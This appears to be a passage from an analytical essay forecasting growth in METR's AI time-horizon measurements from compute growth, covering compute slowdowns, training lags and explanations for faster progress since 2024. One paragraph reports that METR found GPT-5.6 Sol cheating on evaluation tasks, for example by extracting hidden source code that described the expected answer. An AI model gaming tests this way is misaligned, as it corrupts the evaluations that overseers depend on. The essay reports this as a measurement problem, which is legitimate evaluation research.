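| λ and β both 1 | 0.8 years | 2.7 years |
| λ and β both 0.4 | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |

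During the adjustment, algorithms improve faster than the rule predicts. They eventually become twice as efficient as predicted in the second row and 5.7 times as efficient in the third. Very distant milestones therefore arrive about seven and 17 months earlier, respectively, but the horizon still ends up growing at half its old rate.

Slow adjustment could also distort estimates of the research returns, because these estimates assume that past progress was in its steady state. Cunningham and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because algorithms have improved smoothly, but they list measuring the returns outside the steady state as future work.

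### When compute stops growing

If a developer's compute stops growing, the conversion rule gives no further growth in the horizon. In the ideas equation, g_E becomes zero and 1/g_A rises by β every year, so

g_A = g_0 / (1 + βg_0t)

where g_0 is the growth rate when compute stopped growing and t is the number of years since then. After a few years, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and g_A is roughly 1/(βt). Algorithmic growth therefore fades slowly, and its starting rate matters less and less.

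The next table starts from a g_0 of 1.19 and keeps γ at 0.5. Training compute is also frozen, so the horizon grows only through better algorithms.

| Years since compute stopped growing | g_A if β = 1 | Horizon growth if β = 1 | g_A if β = 0.4 | Horizon growth if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.8-fold | 0.61 | 2.3-fold |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.6-fold | 0.35 | 4.6-fold |
| 10 | 0.09 | 3.6-fold | 0.21 | 8.9-fold |

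At the old pace, the horizon would have grown about 380-fold in five years, so the conversion rule's prediction of zero growth is fairly accurate for long tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon would need about 70 years to reach one-month tasks if β is 0.4, and almost 5,900 years if β is 1. The rule is much less accurate for the next doubling, which takes about 19 months if β is 0.4 and two and a half years if β is 1.

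When a milestone is close, its predicted date depends heavily on when compute growth stops. Under one set of parameters, the AI Futures Model predicts that AI will be able to do all coding by early 2030. If training and experimental compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it moves only to March 2031, because the missing compute growth has had little time to accumulate.

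### From new chips to a released model

The ideas equation describes how quickly research responds to compute that is already running. A developer also has to install its chips, train a model on them and release it.

In its data on large American data centres, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed. That delay matters if a compute plan counts money spent on buildings not yet running. Once a building is running, researchers still need time for experiments, and any improvement they find has no effect until a training run uses it.

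Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has also grown, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The limit exists because a longer run supplies more compute but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If the release date is fixed and training starts L years before it, the amount of compute is proportional to L, but the older chips and methods reduce the value of that compute by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and algorithms. The product L × e^(−gL) is largest when L equals 1/g.

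Epoch AI uses yearly progress of threefold in algorithms and 1.35-fold in hardware, so g is about 1.4 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. If algorithmic progress halved, the best length would rise to 14 months. A compute slowdown could therefore lengthen the lag, because developers would lose less by training for longer.

Release can take several more months. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. If release delays lengthen, the horizons of released models grow more slowly even when development has not slowed.

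A constant lag is invisible in steady trends. Suppose the horizon depends on the compute a developer had ℓ years earlier:

ln Y(t) = ln k + c ln X(t − ℓ)

If compute has been growing at a constant rate r, then ln X(t − ℓ) equals ln X(t) − rℓ, and the equation becomes

ln Y(t) = (ln k − crℓ) + c ln X(t)

The slope is still c. The lag only lowers the constant in brackets, which a forecaster estimates from the data anyway. OpenAI's trends up to 2025 would therefore fit equally well with no lag or a two-year lag.

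After compute growth slows, however, the lag changes the forecast dates. The horizon keeps growing at its old rate g for another ℓ years before falling to g'. For milestones the agent reaches after that, the delay shrinks by

ℓ × (g/g' − 1)

If growth halves, a one-year lag shortens the delay by one year. In the example of an agent that starts from two hours, one-month tasks then arrive about 0.2 years late instead of 1.2. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate, the same lag shortens the delay by three years. That is a large correction to the 2025 forecast, in which one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive about four years late.

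Because of lags, the models released in the year after compute growth slows come from chips and research that preceded the slowdown. If horizons stay on trend that year, a forecaster might wrongly conclude that compute matters little.

### A cut in the level of compute

A government order, a war or a bankruptcy could take away computers that a developer already has. Such a loss differs from slower growth, and the constant-elasticity formula handles it badly. With a growth ratio of 1, the formula predicts that a tenfold cut in compute would shorten a two-hour horizon to 12 minutes, although the developer would still have the model with the two-hour horizon.

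The formula also gives different delays for a one-time drop in compute and for slower growth. If compute fell tenfold and then grew at its old rate, it would take 1.9 years to recover, and every later milestone would come 1.9 years late. If growth halved instead, the delay would keep increasing with the length of the task. If compute fell tenfold and stayed at that level, the conversion rule would give zero growth, the same as for a developer that kept all its computers but bought no more.

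In 2026, forecasters used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow a company close to automating AI research. The cut applied equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Progress was about six times slower in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The baseline is a company whose compute also stops growing but isn't cut, so the slowdown would be larger relative to a company that keeps expanding its compute.

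To get this estimate, the forecasters had to change how the model counts training compute. Most such models multiply current algorithmic efficiency by all the training compute a developer has used so far. That total is a stock, but losing computers reduces a flow, the compute the developer can use each year.

Representing the cut in the usual models as a tenfold reduction in the stock overstates the slowdown, because the developer keeps its best model and can continue to train it. The alternative is to keep the stock and add to it more slowly, which understates the slowdown because each new method then raises the value of compute that the developer used years before anyone discovered it.

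The modified model values each unit of training compute by the methods available when the developer uses it. If Z is effective compute and u is the training compute used per year, then

dZ/dt = Au

To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer has accumulated ten units of effective compute and has been adding ten units of training compute a year. It then cuts this to one unit a year, while its algorithms steadily double in efficiency over the first year after the cut.

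| Treatment of the cut | Effective compute just after the cut | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the stock tenfold | 1 | 4 |
| Keep the stock and multiply all of it by the new efficiency | 10 | 22 |
| Apply new methods only to new training | 10 | 11.5 |

In the last row, the growth rate of effective compute, Au/Z, drops to a tenth of its previous value as soon as the cut happens. It then recovers because algorithms improve faster than effective compute grows, until both grow at the same rate.

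From there, the forecasters could calculate the lasting slowdown, N, by comparing the two companies at the same level of capability. The smaller company puts less effort into research, by a factor of 10^λ. It also needs more efficient algorithms to reach that level with a tenth of the training compute, and further improvements to those algorithms are harder to find. Its efficiency has to be 10/N times as high, so

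N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

When λ is 0.4, progress is 3.7 times slower if β is 0.4, five times slower if β is 1, and six times slower if β is 1.7. When λ is 1, progress is ten times slower for any β. The calculation doesn't require γ to be constant, because it compares the time two companies take to cover the same range of effective compute.

The slowdown estimate assumes that λ, the elasticity of research effort with respect to experimental compute, stays constant across a tenfold cut. This is doubtful for a company that still relies mainly on human researchers. Such a company would probably drop its least useful experiments first, so the first halving of its compute might slow its research less than the second. In the AI Futures Model, the assumption is roughly right once AI does most of the research, because experimental compute then limits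 progress. When the forecasters moved the cut to two years before AI can do all coding, the median slowdown fell to about fivefold.

The width of the interval comes mostly from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving now. The simulations treat training as one continuous run, but developers sometimes have to train a new model from scratch to use a new design. That would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown could be somewhat more than sixfold.

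## How the ratio has moved since 2024

The 2025 forecast assumes that the growth ratio will stay near 1, its average for 2018 to 2025. Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster than before, while OpenAI's research compute has kept growing at roughly its old pace. The ratio has therefore risen, but the size of the increase depends on the task suite, the starting year and the kind of compute.

### METR's revised trend

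In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged task suite. The table compares the doubling times on the two suites.

| Period | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figures agree partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both trends. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. METR gave no intervals for the trends since 2024, which are based on fewer models.

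With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows 17-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold at 196 days. The 89-day figure probably overstates the change in pace, because a trend that starts in 2024 begins just after a slow year. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every five months.

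### The recalculated ratio

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures and the likely mix of chips that the company had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its compute grew 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.5-fold in the second, an average logarithmic rate of 1.41 a year.

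A doubling time of 131 days is a growth rate of 1.94 a year, and one of 89 days is a rate of 2.86. The growth ratio is therefore

1.94 / 1.41 = 1.4 on the trend since 2023

2.86 / 1.41 = 2.0 on the trend since 2024

The published ratio of about 1 is based on research compute, but these capacity figures also include the chips that serve customers. Research accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. If its share was also three quarters in 2023, research compute grew about 3.4-fold a year (a rate of 1.22), and the ratios rise to 1.6 and 2.3.

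| Time-horizon trend | Doubling time | Ratio with all compute | Ratio with research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, new suite | 148 days | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, old suite | 188 days | 1.0 | 1.1 |

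The last two rows compare OpenAI's compute with OpenAI's own models. The other rows use METR's trends, which follow the best models from any developer, including some from Anthropic. For OpenAI alone, the ratio rises modestly, and on the old suite it barely rises.

The dates don't match exactly either. The trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 in March, nine months before the first capacity figure. Developers also train models months before releasing them, so the models of 2024 depended partly on compute from 2023, and these figures don't cover that year's growth. If OpenAI's compute grew faster in 2023 than later, the ratios in the table are too high.

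Another mismatch is that year-end capacity measures how fast a company could compute at that moment, while the published fit uses the computation OpenAI bought over a whole year. The two grow equally fast only when growth is steady. H100-equivalents also measure the chips' peak speed, regardless of how fully OpenAI used them.

The compute estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which puts the first ratio in the table between 1.3 and 1.6. Rounding adds about as much uncertainty, since that ratio would be 1.2 if the 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 was really 0.15, and 1.5 if it was really 0.25. Epoch AI also got a broadly similar estimate for 2025 by dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion in cloud computing spending by plausible rental prices.

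### A change inside the fitting period

The faster growth began before the forecast appeared. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, three months before the forecast, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The fitting period of 2018 to 2025 therefore includes a slower phase and the start of a faster one, and its ratio of about 1 averages the two.

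The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2's two seconds in early 2019 to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, then about every five months up to Opus 4.5. The whole record still looks fairly straight on a logarithmic chart, and a straight line can hide the change because the slow phase was longer.

This is a problem for the theory as well as the estimate. Whitfill and colleagues derive a constant γ from the premise that the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates. If horizon growth sped up and compute growth did not, something in the formula c = γ(1 + λ/β) must have changed within the years they used, or some other input must have grown. Their choice was reasonable at the time because, on the old suite, the only one they had, OpenAI's horizons had doubled every 188 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, close to the long-run trend.

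### Scoring the 2025 forecast

Whitfill and colleagues used a scenario in which OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028. Their forecast for 2026 is therefore almost the same as the old seven-month trend, so the record so far tests the value of the ratio but not the effect of a slowdown in compute growth.

On the new suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The next table compares a projection that starts from that figure and doubles every seven months with values from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

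| Model | Release | Projected horizon | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7.1 hours | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) |
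| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 7.9 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

Four of the six estimates are within about 20% of the projection, including both for OpenAI models. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the projected horizon and Mythos Preview has more than twice. However, only the interval for Mythos Preview excludes the projected value, and only narrowly.

The starting value of 214 minutes for GPT-5 is probably a little too high, because it predates METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake. The mistake had made recent models' curves too shallow, which lengthened their estimated horizons. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 8%, from about 5.3 hours to about 4.9. The estimates in the table were made after the correction. A similar drop for GPT-5 would lower all the projections by 8%, which would not change the overall conclusion.

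The 80% horizons are a useful check because they are much shorter and the suite has many more tasks of that length. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. At the seven-month pace, that becomes 66 minutes in February 2026, 73 in March and 80 in April. METR's estimates are 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, 90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54 for GPT-5.4 and about 186 for Mythos Preview. Most of Opus 4.6's lead over the seven-month pace at 50% is absent at 80%, but Mythos Preview is well ahead at both.

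The forecast did well up to March 2026, especially for the company it described. Extrapolating the 89-day doubling time would have given GPT-5.4 a time horizon of more than 18 hours, over three times what METR measured. The first clear departure from the forecast came in April, when the suite was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it.

### The 16-hour ceiling

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

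To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% where there are few or no tasks, so the estimate depends on the curve's assumed shape and a handful of results. The lengths of many long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

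When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the model's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

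Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

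The seven-month projection for June 2026 is 9.6 hours, which could be almost right or too low by a factor of more than 28, depending on the scoring rule. METR considers none of the three numbers robust, but judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

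If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of the 2025 forecast. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 gives about 16 hours in November 2026 and does not reach 40 hours until August 2027. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, while the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours.

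A doubling time of 3.6 months is a continuous growth rate of 2.31 a year. In May, Epoch AI expected the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026. If it grows that much, the ratio calculated using all compute is about 1.7.

Comparing GPT-5 on the old tasks with GPT-6 Astra on the new ones could mislead, because changing the task suite can shift horizons substantially. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. An error of that size would account for less than half of the gap between 16 and 40 hours on a log scale. The new measurements are therefore fairly good evidence that the ratio has stayed above 1, but weaker evidence for any particular value.

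### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

There is also evidence of faster progress beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight types of curve on four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

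The simplest of the eight curves is a straight line, which represents steady progress on these scales. Another consists of two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and one for the rest. A third is a line with at most one bend, at a date estimated from the data. The other five get steeper over time, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

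Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models and scored its predictions for later ones, then added a data point and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. This error is a better guide for forecasting than the fit to past data, because a flexible curve can fit old points well and still predict badly.

Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models show a one-time jump in performance and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the results don't establish the current growth rate.

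WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have probably not focused on this setting in training. The data also included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

The timing fits METR's record, in which the fast growth starts in 2024. But within a few months, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, models began to reason at length, and developers let them use more inference compute on each problem. Epoch AI's split separates models from before and after all these changes, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

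### A one-time gain or a lasting one

Reinforcement learning could have produced a temporary burst of growth. While it uses a small share of training compute, a developer can expand it much faster than the total. Suppose it starts at 2% of training compute and grows 16-fold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 8% after one year and 32% after two, and would pass 100% before the end of the third. Once it uses all the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

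Longer reasoning has a similar limit. An agent that reasons for ten times as long on a task uses roughly ten times as much inference compute, which the published ratio leaves out. Longer reasoning can therefore raise the horizon without any change in γ or research compute. But each further tenfold increase takes more compute than the last, and at some point the extra success does not justify it.

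If the gain was temporary, the horizon stays higher but its growth returns to the old ratio. Three years of doubling every 131 days instead of every 196 gives 2.8 extra doublings, making the horizon about seven times as long as it would have been. The 2025 forecast would then be right about future growth rates, but its dates for milestones would be too late by about a year and a half at the old pace, and by three years once compute growth had halved.

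Progress in 2025 involved no very large jump. ryan_greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could bring eight-hour horizons by August of that year, but GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the task suite METR used at the time.

Alternatively, the elasticity itself may have risen. Perhaps a given percentage increase in reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon more than the same increase in training on text, because reinforcement learning teaches skills that long tasks need, such as noticing and fixing mistakes. The ratio would then stay at 1.4 or more even after reinforcement learning stops growing faster than total compute.

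Epoch AI's steeper line for reasoning models fits this view, but a one-time gain that developers spread over two years would also make the line steeper while it lasted. Only a gain that arrived all at once would raise the line without changing its slope. The study's data on reasoning models cover only about a year and a half, during which developers were still expanding reinforcement learning rapidly.

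METR's November figure is more informative because it comes two years after the first reasoning models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, there is no sign that growth has returned to the old pace. This is evidence against the burst ending early, though it could still end after three or four years.

### Changes in the tasks

Some of the acceleration comes from a change in measurement. METR's revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly by changing the mix of tasks. The estimated horizons of GPT-4's two versions fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the slope between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

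Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and AI also moved through most of that range in this period. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 30 minutes took 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Nearly half of the measured growth may therefore have been unusually easy to achieve.

Growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes, as it should have if METR's tasks were the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had a 320-minute horizon nine months later, which is a doubling time of under four months. The mathematics index in Epoch AI's study, which contains none of METR's tasks, also accelerated. METR's tasks may have exaggerated the acceleration, but they probably don't account for all of it.

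### Progress on work that a program can check

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study consist largely of programming and mathematics. In both fields a program can often check answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Developers have no such check to use in training when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

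METR's November update included some tasks of that kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that forecasters infer from Epoch Capabilities Index scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

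A constant gap of 33 would not affect the growth ratio, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizon. Four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons are not METR measurements. But if the pattern continues, a ratio of 1.4 or 2 applies to automatically scored tasks, and the ratio for ordinary research work is lower.

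This could eventually slow growth in METR's own measure too. Tasks that take people weeks or months probably depend more on judgement than tasks that take an hour do. If METR's longer suites include more of that work, horizons on them may grow more slowly than the recent trend suggests, whatever happens to compute.

### AI-assisted research

AI systems that speed up research would raise the ratio by making algorithms improve faster for the same compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on this. Newsroom America reports its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

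An effect of that size would matter. If algorithms improved twice as fast for the same compute growth, the research returns would double to 1.9 and the model's ratio would rise from 0.89 to 1.3, close to the trend of 1.4 since 2023.

AI-assisted research came too late to explain the start of the acceleration, though. Horizons began to grow faster in 2024, when AI did little useful research, and early-2025 models still slowed experienced developers down. AI-assisted research may have helped keep growth fast in 2026, perhaps by replacing the first gains from reinforcement learning as they run out.

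### What each explanation predicts

The explanations imply different growth rates for the horizon even with the same compute. The table covers two cases, one in which compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and one in which it grows about twofold a year, half that rate on a log scale.

| Explanation | Doubling time if compute growth continues | Doubling time if it halves |
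|---|---|---|
| One-time gain, now over (ratio 0.9) | 6 months | 13 months |
| Lasting rise in the ratio to 1.4 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Lasting rise in the ratio to 2.0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Ratio of 1, plus a new source of growth that does not depend on compute | 4 months | 7 months |

The last row covers the case where compute's effect never changed and something else began to add about 0.5 a year to the horizon's growth. Better training data could do that, and so could AI-assisted research if it did not need more compute. While compute grows steadily, we can't distinguish this case from a higher ratio, because any two steady trends are hard to separate. If AI-assisted research keeps getting stronger, doubling times could shorten while compute growth slows.

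The other two explanations concern what the horizon measures. If the flat stretch of difficulty inflated the ratio, horizon growth above 30 minutes should be slower than the trend since 2024. It has been somewhat slower, with a doubling about every 3.6 to 4 months instead of every 3. If the gains come mainly from checkable work, horizons on automatically scored tasks should keep growing faster than those on open-ended tasks.

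Only the middle column can be tested now, because compute growth has not slowed yet. If the horizon goes back to doubling every six or seven months while compute still quadruples each year, that would point to a one-time gain. Doubling about every four months would rule that out for now, but the other rows would remain possible. OpenAI's spending plans imply that growth in its research compute will slow sharply after 2027, so the models of 2028 and 2029 should be the first to show how much horizon growth slows when compute growth does.
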